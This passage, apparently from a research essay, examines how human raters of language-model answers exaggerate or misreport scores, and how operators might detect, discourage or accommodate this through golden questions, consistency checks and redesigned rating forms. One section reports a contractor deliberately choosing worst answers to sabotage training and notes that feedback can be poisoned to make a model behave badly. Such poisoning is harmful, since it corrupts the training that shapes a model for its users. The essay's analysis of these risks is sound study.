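max(q(A), q(B)) < r

where q is the quality she perceives in each answer and r is the lowest quality she will accept. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell a higher r from closer scrutiny, which lowers q. For the same reason, they couldn't identify a voter who acts as if her r were higher than it is.

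If the voters' standards did rise, every vote may have been truthful even though the meaning of a vote changed over time. Similarly, the trainers of virtual dogs scolded a good dog for a detour they praised in a bad one. An operator that pools labels from 2023 and 2024 could mistake such a change for a decline in the model or a campaign by raters.

The researchers also removed most of the drift. For each of 18 models, they estimated the monthly change from votes on pairs that didn't include that model, then subtracted it. The average rise fell from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. An operator could use the same method to remove exaggeration that grows over time among all raters. It would miss exaggeration that was there from the start, or that only a few raters practise.

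### Contractors who break the rules

Paid raters work under written rules, so their departures from those rules are easier to identify. In September 2026, *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) used leaked documents to describe how contractors read real ChatGPT conversations to help improve OpenAI's models. A week later, *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), published by the news site 404 Media, reported that companies had dismissed several contractors on OpenAI projects for using AI to do the work. According to one internal document, more than ten thousand contractors worked on some projects.

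Mercor, a company that supplies some of these contractors, told Cox that its contracts forbid the use of language models and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used one. One dismissed contractor said, "I just needed a little boost." A contractor who hands her ratings to a chatbot deprives the operator of her judgment, but she does it to save effort rather than to change how the model behaves.

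The leaked documents include instructions for contractors who review other contractors' work. Reviewers must not use AI-detection software, which the instructions describe as unreliable, and must not tell a contractor why they suspect her of using AI, because that would help her hide it. They should "judge the overall pattern, not one clue." The clues include repeated words, typical AI punctuation and very fast work. The painkiller rater's work would show none of these, because she reads each answer and writes her own comments at a normal speed.

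Another contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, told Cox that they sometimes chose the worst answer to sabotage training and at other times chose at random. This is a first-hand account of misreporting meant to change a model, but it comes from one anonymous person whose motive was hostile. Attackers can also poison feedback to make a model behave badly.

The closest accounts of well-intentioned strategic feedback come from users of music and video services who told Cen and colleagues that they used likes and dislikes to steer their recommendations. Contractors who exaggerate their ratings to make a model safer are unlikely to appear in stories about dismissals, however common they are. They may not think they are breaking a rule, and a reviewer checking their work would see a strict score for a real omission.

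### Test questions with known answers

Operators can slip in questions to which they already know the answer. Liu and colleagues, who call these golden questions, study them with a principal–agent model, the standard economic model of an employer who can't see how hard an employee works. The annotator chooses a level of commitment, θ, between 0 and 1. In one version of the model, she judges carefully with probability θ and otherwise tosses a coin. In another, she follows a modified Bradley–Terry formula:

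P(picks A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−θ × (r(A) − r(B))))

When θ is 1, this is the ordinary formula, and when θ is 0, she picks at random. The company estimates θ from her answers to n golden questions and adds a bonus to her base pay if the estimate is high enough. She weighs the chance of the bonus against the effort.

An annotator adjusts her effort to the test, which limits how much extra questions improve its reliability. If her effort were fixed, the chance of a wrong verdict would fall exponentially with the number of questions, so doubling the number might cut it from 1% to about 0.01%. But when the company asks many questions, a diligent annotator is almost certain to pass, so she can relax until she is only just good enough. Her result then still depends partly on luck, because she is near the pass mark.

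Liu and colleagues prove that the variance of the pass-or-fail result therefore shrinks much more slowly, at a rate of Θ(1/√(n log n)), if the company sets the bonus so that she still chooses the effort it wants. Θ means that the best scheme achieves this rate and no scheme can beat it in general. The company's loss from being unable to watch her work shrinks at the same rate. Going from 10 questions to 100 reduces 1/√(n log n) by a factor of about 4.5, and going from 100 to 1,000 reduces it by about 3.9. Liu and colleagues suggest using between a few tens and a hundred questions.

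The theory also explains their two criteria for golden questions. The answers should be highly certain because, on a question that splits careful people evenly, a thoughtful annotator looks the same as one who guesses. The questions should look ordinary so that annotators treat them like the rest. To find such questions, the company can use an existing reward model that predicts the probability p that people prefer the first answer. The company then selects the questions with the highest certainty, measured as 2 × |p − 1/2|, and may have experts check them.

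Liu and colleagues tested this with 90 annotators on Prolific. Each chose the safer answer in nine pairs, two of which were golden questions. For half the annotators, the golden questions looked like the other pairs. For the other half, they included an instruction such as "please select Response 2". Anyone who got both right earned a bonus. Among annotators with disguised questions, those who passed got 92.2% of the other seven pairs right, compared with 81.1% for those who failed. With visible instructions, the gap was smaller, at 90.3% compared with 83.3%.

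The other seven pairs also had fairly clear answers, so the experiment shows how well golden questions predict careful work on easy cases. It doesn't measure how well they detect a rater who exaggerates only when the answer is debatable. This gap is hard to close because, under the first criterion, a question with a debatable answer can't be a golden question.

The model also cannot represent her exaggeration. If she answered honestly, she would pick the cautious answer in 73 of 100 pairs, but she picks it in 95. Fitting that rate requires a θ of about 3, but the scale stops at 1, so she gets the highest possible score for commitment. If the company extended the scale and treated values above 1 as suspicious, it would also suspect the nurse who sincerely sees a bigger difference between the two answers.

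A company could still add debatable items and use an expert panel's verdict as the correct answer, but this would identify raters who disagree with the panel, whatever their reasons. If the company chooses questions with a reward model trained on exaggerated ratings, the model may predict with high confidence that an answer without a liver warning is worse, and an honest rater who disagrees would fail.

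### Consistency checks and the 18.6% figure

Operators can also show raters the same item twice, or reword it the second time. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of the items would add $250 to a $5,000 rating job. In existing datasets, they found a person who rated the same exchange, "Hello" and a routine greeting in reply, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. Another person gave a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls a harm score of 100 in one wording and 0 in another.

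Their finding that dropping inconsistent raters flipped 18.6% of majority verdicts on harm uses a different measure. It comes from a dataset by Li, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *PluriHarms*, who had 100 people rate the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues grouped the prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated for each rater and theme

inconsistency = variance of her ratings within the theme / variance expected in random sets of her ratings

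They then simulated panels of five raters. A prompt counted as harmful if most of the panel rated it above the midpoint of the scale. They compared panels drawn from all raters with panels drawn only from the more consistent half.

In their appendix, Li and colleagues count 17 flipped prompts when only the consistent half votes, and 11 when only the inconsistent half does. Out of 150 prompts, 17 would be 11.3%. The headline figure might combine both counts, since 28 out of 150 is 18.7%, or it might leave out some prompts. Even at the lower figure, an operator's choice of filter can change about one verdict in nine. But they deliberately chose mostly borderline prompts, so a filter would probably flip fewer verdicts in ordinary data.

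The more consistent half also rated prompts as more harmful, by 13.2 points on average. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that unstable raters are more permissive. But exaggeration can also make a rater look consistent on this measure. Li and colleagues designed the prompts to range from benign to clearly harmful, so a careful rater should often give quite different scores within a theme.

Suppose two people rate five prompts about self-harm, and random sets of either person's ratings have a variance of 1,000:

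| Rater | Ratings | Variance | Inconsistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 20, 40, 60, 80, 100 | 800 | 0.8 |
| Exaggerates to make the model cautious | 90, 95, 100, 100, 100 | 16 | 0.016 |

The filter would remove the honest rater before the one who exaggerates, so using it against strategic feedback could increase the share of feedback that is strategic.

A strategic rater has an aim, which usually makes her ratings more regular, so inconsistency isn't a sign of strategy. She can still fail a repeat test, for example if she praises a mediocre answer while the model is poor and marks it down once the model has improved. But an honest rater can also fail if her standards rise, as raters' standards seem to have done on Chatbot Arena, so a failed repeat test doesn't reveal a rater's motive.

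Ghafouri and colleagues found that raters' background and personality hardly predicted who would be inconsistent. They leave open whether filtering out inconsistent raters improves the trained model, and they don't claim to detect strategic raters.

### Modelling disagreement and attention

An operator can try to model why raters disagree, rather than remove them. Siththaranjan and colleagues, for example, train reward models to predict a spread of scores for each answer. A wide spread suggests that something hidden from the model, such as the rater's circumstances or values, affects the score.

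Disagreement often clusters around particular questions. In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Agaba and Amiyo studied HateXplain, a collection of posts that annotators had labelled for hate speech, and found that 42.6% of all disagreement was over whether a post was hateful or only offensive. They attribute this to different values about where hate begins. They trained one classifier on single labels and another on soft labels, which can preserve a split among annotators. Both classifiers were right about 80% of the time on posts where annotators agreed and about 58% where they didn't.

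Raters' backgrounds can explain some disagreement. Li and colleagues found that people who had experienced more abuse online tended to rate prompts as more harmful, and that safety models predicted ratings better when adapted to individual people.

None of this separates exaggeration from a sincere minority view. On the five-point scale, each rating is the sum of two things that the operator can't see:

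rating = judgment + exaggeration

The nurse's 5 is her honest rating, while the painkiller rater's 5 is an honest 2 plus 3 points of exaggeration. A model can learn to predict both 5s perfectly without being able to separate the honest rating from the exaggeration. It would probably place the two women in the same group and preserve their apparently shared view. That protects the nurse's honest rating, but it also gives the other rater the influence she wanted.

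Ordinary users pose a further problem because the operator doesn't choose their questions. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, point out that it can't slip in golden questions or make users judge the same answers again. They propose a way to estimate how attentive each user is from normal use. When ChatGPT shows two answers and asks which is better, the operator could take one from a stronger model and one from a weaker model. Attentive users should pick the stronger model's answer more often than chance:

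P(user picks the stronger model's answer) = 1/2 + η × (μ − 1/2)

Here μ is how often a fully attentive user would pick the stronger model, and η is the user's attentiveness, from 0 to 1. If μ is 70%, a half-attentive user picks the stronger model 60% of the time, and someone who clicks at random picks it 50% of the time. The algorithm alternates between estimating each user's attentiveness and updating its estimates for the whole group. The operator can then train only on labels from attentive users.

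The operator needs outside information about μ. A user who picks the stronger model 60% of the time could be fully attentive (η = 1) with μ = 0.6, or barely attentive (η = 0.2) with μ = 1. Cai and Li suggest having experts label a few tens of examples to estimate μ. Their main analysis assumes that μ is the same for every user.

Suppose a user judges honestly except on medical questions, which make up 10% of her comparisons. On those, she always picks the more cautious answer, which each model writes half the time. She then picks the stronger model 68% of the time overall instead of 70%, so her estimated attentiveness is 0.9 and the operator keeps her labels. The operator could hardly notice the difference, because even over 2,000 comparisons, chance alone would typically move her share by about a percentage point.

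A nurse who asks only about medicines could score much lower. If she honestly prefers the weaker model's caution half the time, her estimated attentiveness is 0, the same as for someone who clicks at random. When users' tastes differ, Cai and Li suggest grouping them or taking their questions into account. This could correct the nurse's score, but it still wouldn't show whether she reports her real preferences.

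### Most flagged raters may be honest

Suppose an operator with 1,000 raters, 5% of whom exaggerate, nevertheless finds a fairly good test for exaggeration. The test catches 80% of those who exaggerate and wrongly flags 10% of those who don't.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exaggerate | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Honest | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

The test flags 135 raters, and 95 of them are honest. A flagged rater therefore has only a 30% chance of being an exaggerator, even though the test classifies 89.5% of all raters correctly. Honest raters outnumber exaggerators by so much that a small error rate among the honest ones produces most of the flags.

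If the operator removes everyone it flags, the share of exaggerators falls from 5% to about 1.2%, but it loses a tenth of its honest raters. For at least half of the flagged raters to be exaggerators, the test could wrongly flag no more than 4.2% of honest raters. The share of flagged raters who are exaggerators also depends on how common exaggeration is. It would be 77% if 30% of all raters exaggerated, but only 7% if 1% did. No operator appears to have published how common exaggeration is among raters of language models, and the laboratory figures vary too much to provide an estimate.

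A second test would help if its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first. With the same error rates, it would reduce the 135 suspects to about 42, of whom 32 exaggerate. But the nurse would fail both tests, because both flag unusually strict ratings.

Wrong flags would therefore probably fall mostly on people with rare knowledge or unusual values, whose ratings may be the hardest to replace. Removing 95 honest people at random would mostly reduce the number of ratings, but removing an operator's nurses could make the model less safe. Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) similarly criticize quality control in general, arguing that reducing quality to performance thresholds ignores the expertise people need to classify socially sensitive material.

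An operator can learn more about the group than about any one person. If it knows the test's error rates, and p is the share of raters who exaggerate, then the share it flags should be

0.8p + 0.1(1 − p)

Setting this equal to 13.5% gives p = 5%. The operator now knows how common the problem is, though not which 50 people are responsible. But to learn the error rates first, it needs a situation where it can tell exaggeration from sincere strictness.

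### A test that could identify intent

Strategic raters respond to how the operator will use their ratings, and honest raters have no reason to. The proposed adaptation of the music-player experiment, in which people score the same answers after hearing different accounts of that use, relies on this. Adding a group whose scores are capped would also help to separate exaggeration from sterner but honest judgment. The operator would assign raters at random to four groups:

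1. **Report:** the ratings will go into a written report and will not train any model.
2. **Training:** the ratings will train a model, together with those of many other raters.
3. **Sole rater:** the ratings will train a model, and nobody else is rating these answers.
4. **Capped:** as in the training group, but scores of 3, 4 and 5 will all have the same effect.

The operator can make all four statements true by handling each group's ratings as it promised, so it doesn't have to deceive anyone.

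Raters in the training group might read more carefully, which could affect the result. To prevent this, the operator could print the main fault beside each answer, such as missing advice for people with liver disease, so that all raters know about it and only have to judge how serious it is. Raters might also honestly call an answer more dangerous if they imagine a model repeating it to millions of people. The instructions should therefore ask all groups how much harm the answer could do to one person who reads it.

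The main measure is how often raters give debatable answers a 5. The explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | Training group, compared with report group | Sole-rater group, compared with report group | Capped group, compared with training group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence exaggeration | More 5s | No difference | Fewer 5s |
| Teaching exaggeration | More 5s | More 5s | Fewer 5s |
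| Sterner but honest judgment, because training feels more serious | More 5s | More 5s | No difference |
| Honest disagreement | No difference | No difference | No difference |

The capped group helps distinguish strategic raters from raters who feel more responsible. Hearing about the cap gives a rater who feels more responsible no reason to soften her judgment. But a strategic rater who thinks an answer deserves a 2 gains nothing by going beyond 3, so she can get the effect she wants with a smaller lie. Golden questions would still help check that all the groups took similar care.

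The experiment needs many people if exaggeration is rare. Suppose honest raters give an average of 20% of the debatable answers a score of 5, with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points between raters, and exaggerators give all of them a 5. If 5% of raters exaggerate, the training group's average rises by 4 percentage points. The operator would need about 750 people in each of the two groups for an 80% chance of detecting this rise at the 5% significance level. If 30% exaggerate, the operator would need about 33 per group.

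The operator could instead put the same person through two of the conditions in turn. A difference between that person's ratings would not reliably show that they had exaggerated, because people can change their ratings considerably even when their incentives stay the same. They might also guess the purpose once they had seen both sets of instructions.

Raters must also believe what the operator tells them. Contractors who have spent years training models may assume that every rating is eventually used for training, whatever they are told. They would then exaggerate in the report group too, and the comparison would underestimate how common exaggeration is. New recruits might be more trusting, but they would have had less time to form views about how the model should change.

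## Whether to detect, discourage or welcome strategic feedback

Most of the raters flagged by a test for exaggeration may be honest, so an operator might consider accepting strategic feedback, or even inviting it, instead of trying to detect it. The argument for this is that honest ratings leave out information the operator needs, which exaggeration can supply.

### What honest comparisons leave out

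Siththaranjan and colleagues (2023) gave the example of a college admissions chatbot. Most customers would rather not read about the Pell Grant, so training on customers' comparisons makes the chatbot mention it less often. The majority gain slightly, but low-income students lose help working out how to afford college.

Suppose there are ten customers, and each one always picks the answer she prefers. The table compares two possible situations, with made-up values for seeing the information:

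| | Value to each of eight well-off customers | Value to each of two low-income customers | Average value | Customers who want to see it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The grant matters greatly | −1 | +20 | +3.2 | 2 of 10 |
| The grant matters a little | −1 | +2 | −0.4 | 2 of 10 |

On average, customers benefit from the information in the first situation but not in the second, yet the operator receives the same labels in both. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no deterministic method that learns only from comparisons can always rank answers by their average benefit, even with unlimited data.

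The same problem arises when only one person's preferences count. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, compare a model that corrects a dangerous medical error on one question with a model that improves the style of two other answers. The second model wins two of the three comparisons, although in their example the medical correction is worth 100 and each change of style only 0.2. The Bradley–Terry formula can't recover this difference from how consistently people choose. Nearly everyone prefers safe medical advice to dangerous advice, but avoiding an obvious spelling mistake wins almost as consistently, so the formula gives the two improvements about the same value.

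### Whether exaggeration puts it back

Some voting theorists think that strategic behaviour can restore information about how much each voter has at stake. Lehtinen (2007), in *The Borda rule is also intended for dishonest men*, simulated elections under the Borda count with sincere voters and with strategic voters, who maximised their expected benefit. The strategic voters more often elected the candidate with the highest total welfare. According to *Welfare effects of strategic voting under scoring rules* (2022), Lehtinen's explanation is that people with more at stake are more likely to vote strategically. The improvement was largest under plurality voting, where each voter names one candidate. The share of elections won by the candidate with the highest total welfare rose from about 35% to as much as 95%. Lehtinen (2015), in *A welfarist critique of social choice theory*, concludes that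 strategic voting is beneficial if one accepts that different people's gains can be compared.

When lying is risky, the result of a vote can reflect how much each voter cares, because only those who care enough gain by lying. Suppose honest voting would give a voter her second choice. If she falsely ranks a rival answer last, she has an 80% chance of getting her favourite and a 20% chance of getting the worst answer. Everyone values the second choice at 10 more than the worst answer. A low-income student who values her favourite at 20 more than her second choice gains 14 on average by lying. A well-off student who values his favourite at only 1 more would lose 1.2 on average, so he votes honestly.

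Exaggerating a score usually carries little risk. In the Karlsruhe budget experiment, people exaggerated even when doing so was worth about a cent a round, so an exaggerated report was weak evidence of how much the person cared.

Exaggeration can also hurt the people it is supposed to protect. Suppose the ten customers score the grant information from 0 to 10, and the chatbot includes it if the average is above 5. When everyone scores honestly, the low-income students give it 10 and the well-off students give it 4, so the average is 5.2 and the information stays. If just one well-off student reports 0 instead of 4, the average falls to 4.8 and the chatbot drops it. The low-income students can't offset this because they have already given the highest score. *A General Impossibility Theorem on Pareto Efficiency and Bayesian Incentive Compatibility* (2023) attributes inefficient results under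 score-based voting to this incentive to exaggerate.

Strategic voting therefore has the best chance of helping when the operator collects comparisons, which don't directly record how strongly raters prefer one answer to another. Even then, real raters may not behave like Lehtinen's simulated voters, who calculated their best vote. Few people in the Bonn experiment manipulated a Borda count when they couldn't see the other votes. A rater who does lie successfully may manage it because she understands voting rules, not because she cares a great deal.

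### Faults that the guidelines miss

A rater might also exaggerate because the operator's instructions overlook something important. If the guidelines define a "dangerous" answer as one that states the wrong dose, the painkiller answer passes, even though it could harm someone with liver disease.

There is good evidence that people notice faults that automated checks miss. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, collected complaints from real chatbot conversations and had models revise the criticised answers, with and without seeing the complaint. A large model fixed the problem in 89% of cases when it saw the complaint and 70% when it didn't. A small model fixed it in 53% and 26% of cases. When only the revision based on the complaint had fixed the problem, a strong model acting as judge preferred that revision only 34%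 of the time for the large model and 54% for the small one.

These figures are approximate, because human annotators often disagreed with the automated check of whether a revision had fixed the problem. The check was much more reliable on answers that the researchers had deliberately damaged, in some cases by deleting a detail needed for safety. Feedback raised the share of these answers that were repaired from 86.3% to 95.6% for the large model and from 42.7% to 77.9% for the small one.

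However, the users in the real conversations put their complaints into words. An operator can't tell from a 5 on the painkiller answer that the answer should mention liver disease. The study is a reason to ask raters what they have noticed, but it doesn't support letting them overstate their scores.

### When a little manipulation helps the learner

A mathematical model from November 2026 comes closer to supporting manipulation itself. In *Learning under Bounded Manipulation for Quadratic Incentive Design*, Güçlü, Bose and Başar study a leader who repeatedly sets incentives for a follower. The best incentives depend on a number that only the follower knows, and the leader estimates it from noisy observations of his actions. The follower knows how she learns, so he can change his actions to shift her estimate. The leader's regret is how much worse she does than a leader who knows the number.

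In one example, the leader uses a learning rule with a built-in bias. When the true number is 1, her estimate averages about 0.46. The follower wants her to believe that it is 3, so he pushes the estimate up, which at first brings it closer to the truth. For small amounts of manipulation, the formula that Güçlü and colleagues derive gives approximately

change in average regret = −0.046 × √c + 1.3 × c

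where c is the follower's manipulation budget per round. Regret falls if c is below about 0.0012 and rises if it is higher. The best improvement is only about 0.3% of the leader's regret without manipulation, and a budget of 0.01 increases regret by nearly 6%.

The result also depends on how heavily the leader weighs the cost of the follower's actions. A little manipulation helps her when this weight is 1 or 1.5, but any manipulation hurts her when it is 2. Her estimate still becomes more accurate at first, but the harm from his distorted actions outweighs that benefit.

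The leader could do much better with a learning rule from Güçlü and colleagues that averages all past observations and corrects for the bias. Without manipulation, her average regret under this rule shrinks towards zero as the rounds continue. They also prove that no learning rule can protect her fully in the worst case. Once the follower's total budget exceeds roughly the logarithm of the number of rounds, her worst-case regret under any rule grows in proportion to the budget, until it reaches the number of rounds.

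This setup differs greatly from RLHF. The model has one follower, whereas an operator has many raters who disagree. The follower knows the learning rule exactly, which raters seldom do. Manipulation also reduces his utility by an amount that grows with its square, so he has a reason to stay moderate, but a rater can click 5 as easily as 2. The closest equivalent in RLHF might be the penalty for drifting from the starting model, which the painkiller rater's 5 can partly offset. But if the operator knew the penalty was too strong, it could reduce the penalty by the right amount without relying on her to guess how far to exaggerate.

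### What welcoming exaggeration would cost

Welcoming exaggeration would give more influence to people who know how the operator combines ratings or who are willing to overstate their views. These aren't necessarily the people with the most at stake. A low-income student applying to college may have little time to learn how a chatbot is trained, and a scrupulous nurse may refuse to call a mildly careless answer dangerous. Systems that rely on honest ratings also favour some people, such as those with time to give feedback, but the operator can find out who takes part and recruit others. It can't correct for exaggeration in the same way because it can't see who exaggerates.

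Wojtowicz and colleagues describe self-serving misreports as harming others, but well-intentioned misreports can do so too. If the painkiller rater makes a shared model more cautious, she may protect people with liver disease, but the model may then tell a parent with a feverish child at night to ask a pharmacist instead of saying what dose to give.

She could answer that every rating of a shared model affects other people, and that she may be right about what patients need. If she is, the operator could openly give patients more protection. Wojtowicz and colleagues propose that the operator maximise total welfare while keeping every person's welfare above a chosen floor. They prove this is equivalent to giving extra weight to anyone who would otherwise fall below the floor. When they applied the method to their data on chatbot answers, nobody fell below the floor, but average welfare declined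 as they raised it.

In the college example, a floor could keep the grant information in without anyone having to exaggerate. Raters could still cheat by pretending that a model would harm them, as they can with MaxMin-RLHF. The operator could reduce this risk by setting floors for groups, such as low-income students, and independently checking who belongs to them.

When raters exaggerate in opposite directions, the operator also loses information. Suppose one rater wants more warnings and marks every flawed answer 5, while another wants shorter answers and marks them all 1:

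| Flaw in the answer | Honest ratings | Honest average | Exaggerated ratings | Exaggerated average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advice for people with liver disease | 2 and 1 | 1.5 | 5 and 1 | 3 |
| No maximum daily dose | 4 and 3 | 3.5 | 5 and 1 | 3 |

Such exaggerations balance each other, but the operator can no longer tell that both raters think the second flaw is worse.

Finally, nobody can check the reasons behind a strategic score. A second person can check an honest 2 against the written definition of a 2, even without knowing the rater's reasons. To evaluate the painkiller rater's 5, that person would need to know what she wants the model to do and how she thinks training works. Even if she is right about liver disease, she could be wrong about training, and her 5 might then teach the model to withhold doses.

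### Whether honest ratings would be enough

Even if every rater were honest, comparisons would still not record how strongly raters prefer one response to another, and some would have no settled opinion to report. The operator would also have to decide who rates what, and that choice can change the model as much as dishonest ratings can.

Liu and colleagues call the deliberate use of these decisions feedback gerrymandering. In their example, Alice is more likely than Bob to call health answers unsafe, while Bob is more likely to call political answers unsafe. If Alice rates a health answer and Bob rates a political one, the operator is more likely to receive two "unsafe" labels than if they swap. Both raters are honest and do the same amount of work either way.

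Besides their test with road videos, the researchers used a dataset in which 104 people had judged the safety of the same chatbot conversations. They simulated a project in which each person rated three of 104 training items and each item received three ratings. An algorithm used people's judgments of 100 other items to choose assignments likely to produce "unsafe" labels, without changing the workloads, the number of raters per item or the mix of genders. The researchers then trained a small language model on the honest ratings that each assignment produced.

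In one split of the data, the model flagged 15.64% of held-out items as unsafe after ordinary assignments and 72.37% after steered ones. In another split, the share rose from 0% to 5.02%. The effect varies greatly, and the first result may be unusual. Two tests on a larger set of conversations found increases of 8.9 and 6.1 percentage points, though the second estimate was so uncertain that there may have been no effect. In the second test, models trained on different random assignments disagreed on about 13% of decisions, so even an operator that doesn't try to steer the model can get a partly arbitrary result.

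Steering works only if the person making the assignments knows which subjects each rater is strict about. A rater who is equally strict about everything contributes the same number of strict ratings whichever subjects she is assigned. In the video test, Liu and colleagues kept each person's past ratings but shuffled which videos they belonged to. After this, the average gap between models steered towards high and low scores fell from 7 points on a 100-point scale to about zero.

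The researchers also compared reassigning honest raters with falsifying labels. They set 120 targets, most of which specified the majority verdict on every item, and calculated the fewest changes each method needed to reach them. Reassignment couldn't reach 29 of the targets. Where both methods worked and some change was necessary, reassignment took between one and two times as many changes as flipping labels. These calculations used every rater's actual judgments, which a real operator wouldn't know in advance. Still, an employee who controls the schedule and wants a more cautious model may have little need for raters who exaggerate.

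Liu and colleagues tested three remedies:

- **Fixing half the assignments in advance:** a public rule that ignored people's judgments set half of the assignments. In the video test, the gap between models steered up and down fell from 7.04 to 2.76 points for one type of model and from 9.00 to 3.47 for another. The operator lost no ratings.
- **Content quotas:** each person had to rate a set number of items from each group of similar items. In the video test, this reduced the gap from 6.54 points under a comparison rule with arbitrary groups to 4.99. It didn't clearly help with chatbot conversations, and on one measure it made steering more effective.
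- **Calibration:** the researchers adjusted each video model's scores using a separate set of ratings. Matching the average score still left differences in how many videos the models flagged as hazardous. Also adjusting the spread of the scores left no clear difference, though the estimates were imprecise.

They also recommend recording how the operator assigned the work and what it knew about the raters at the time. Fixing assignments in advance also makes it harder for raters to choose the subjects on which they most want to influence the model, but it doesn't stop a rater from exaggerating when she receives a question on one of those subjects, such as medicine.

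### Separating the judgment from the wish

The painkiller rater uses one number to report both how bad the answer is and how much she wants the model to change. The operator could ask about these separately:

| Question | Her answer |
|---|---|
| How dangerous is this answer, from 1 to 5? | 2 |
| How important is it that the model improves on questions like this? | Very important |
| What should change, and why? | Mention that people with liver disease should take less, because the usual dose can harm them |

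She can now leave her rating at 2 and no longer has to exaggerate to be heard. *UrduMMLU* (2026), a set of test questions in Urdu, used a similar separation. Annotators chose the best answer to each question and could separately flag a problem with the question, adding a short note.

Whitfill and Slocum tested a way to measure how strongly people prefer one answer to another. They asked five labellers how much they would pay to replace one answer with the other, and collected more than 25,000 judgments. Labellers reported that this took about 6–10% longer than a plain comparison. In one experiment, labellers rated individual answers and then said which of two whole models they preferred. Training on the amounts selected the preferred model in 90.27% of 401 cases, while training on plain comparisons did so in 83.29%. In a fuller training test, using the amounts gave better results on differences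 of substance but worse on differences of style.

Nobody paid the amounts they stated, and the method assumes that people state them honestly. A strategic rater could exaggerate her answer to the second question instead of the first. Whitfill and Slocum suggest dividing each labeller's amounts by their standard deviation, which would cancel the effect of doubling every amount. But this would also hide real differences, because a student with a lot at stake on every question would look the same as one who cares little about any. And the painkiller rater could still inflate only the amounts for medical questions.

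An operator could also give each rater 100 points to divide among all the changes she wants, so that putting more on medicines would mean putting less on something else. A rater who cared only about medicines would put all 100 points there, much as the Karlsruhe voters did with their favourite projects. But her judgment of the answer would remain separate, so the operator could ignore the points and still know that she considered the answer mildly careless.

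The operator could also estimate how common exaggeration was by giving the new form's three questions to a random half of its raters and only the first question to the rest. If the raters with three questions gave fewer 5s, some of the others had probably been using the danger score to express a wish. This wouldn't prove that they had done so deliberately, since the extra questions might just make the first one clearer.

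Written reasons take longer to read, but other people can check them. A pharmacist can confirm the advice about liver disease without guessing the rater's motives. Reasons also help show who should benefit from a change. In Don-Yehiya and colleagues' study, one user asked for a pasta recipe and then said it should be vegan, which is useful feedback for that user but not for everyone. A language model classified only 47.9% of the complaints from real conversations as ones that should affect answers to all future users. A human reviewer agreed with 86.1% of its classifications in a sample.

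An and Du say it is an open problem which kinds of feedback would be enough to identify a desirable compromise among people who disagree. A three-question form doesn't solve this, because the operator still has to decide how much each wish should count.

### Letting raters challenge the guidelines

If the painkiller rater thinks the guidelines treat missing warnings too lightly, she needs a way to say so outside the rating. In *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (2025), experts on data for systems such as self-driving cars complained that annotators sometimes had no way to ask for clarification. One expert said that the guidelines didn't define which pedestrians were "relevant", so annotators interpreted the word differently. Another said that annotators "should not have to read 140 pages".

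The operator could begin with a trial round. In *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026), annotators first worked on about 50 samples, asked questions and helped to reveal missing rules. The researchers revised the guidelines before five people labelled each item, and they treated the remaining disagreement as real. All five people gave different labels for only about 1% of items, which the researchers present as evidence that the guidelines were now clear. This is weak evidence, because five people choosing at random among five labels would all differ less than 4% of the time.

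A company can also discover problems after the trial. *A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks* (2025) describes a project in which internal annotators could talk to the researchers but external ones couldn't. The researchers used comments from the internal group to improve the video tutorials and guidelines for the external group, but never learned what the external annotators thought of the tutorials. A company that hires contractors through an outside firm could similarly keep in direct contact with a few of them.

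Suppose the painkiller rater proposes a rule that any answer omitting a warning for a high-risk group should get at least a 4. If the operator agrees, a 4 becomes the truthful rating, and every rater applies the same standard. If the operator refuses, she may keep marking such answers 5, but she would then know that she was overriding a decision rather than filling a gap in the rules. Knowing this might discourage some well-intentioned raters, but not the most determined.

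### Publishing or withholding the rule

An operator that keeps its method of combining ratings secret makes it harder for raters to bury a rival answer in comparisons, but does little to stop them from exaggerating scores. Secrecy also gives an advantage to anyone who learns the method from a colleague. In the interviews about annotation quality, experts said annotators often didn't know what their labels were for and so judged inconsistently.

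If the rule makes honesty the best choice, the operator has little reason to hide it. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that under random dictatorship, a rater can't gain by lying even if she doesn't know her chance of being selected, as long as that chance doesn't depend on her report. Publishing the chances would therefore do no harm, and it would let people object to any they thought unfair.

Publishing a rule that rewards exaggeration is riskier, since some raters would learn to exploit it. An operator that averages ratings could still explain what each score means, who gives ratings and how it assigns the work. It should hide raters' scores from one another until everyone has finished, because the Bonn voters manipulated much more often when they could see the votes.

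### Personal and shared models

Most objections to strategic feedback concern its effect on other people, so they matter much less when someone trains an assistant only for herself. If the painkiller rater wants her own assistant to be extremely careful, she isn't taking influence from anyone. Exaggerating can still backfire if the assistant learns to withhold doses, so the operator should let her write an instruction such as "always mention liver disease", which would express her preference much more precisely than a run of 5s.

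For a shared model, the right response depends on the rater's role. If she is a contractor, the operator can reasonably insist on a 2 and invite her to challenge the policy separately. If she is a patient, the operator should also weigh how much the change matters to her and what other patients want. The operator should not delete her ratings in either case just because they are strict, because that might also delete a sincere nurse's ratings.

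Personal models can reduce conflict over shared ones, because people who want more warnings can have them without imposing them on everyone. But An and Du warn that attempts to protect minorities through personalisation could become unstable or let manipulators target the models of particular groups. Personal settings also help only people who know what to ask for. A student who has never heard of the Pell Grant won't tell her chatbot to mention it, and a person who doesn't know that liver disease changes the safe dose of a painkiller won't ask to be warned about it. So the shared model still has to include such information by default.
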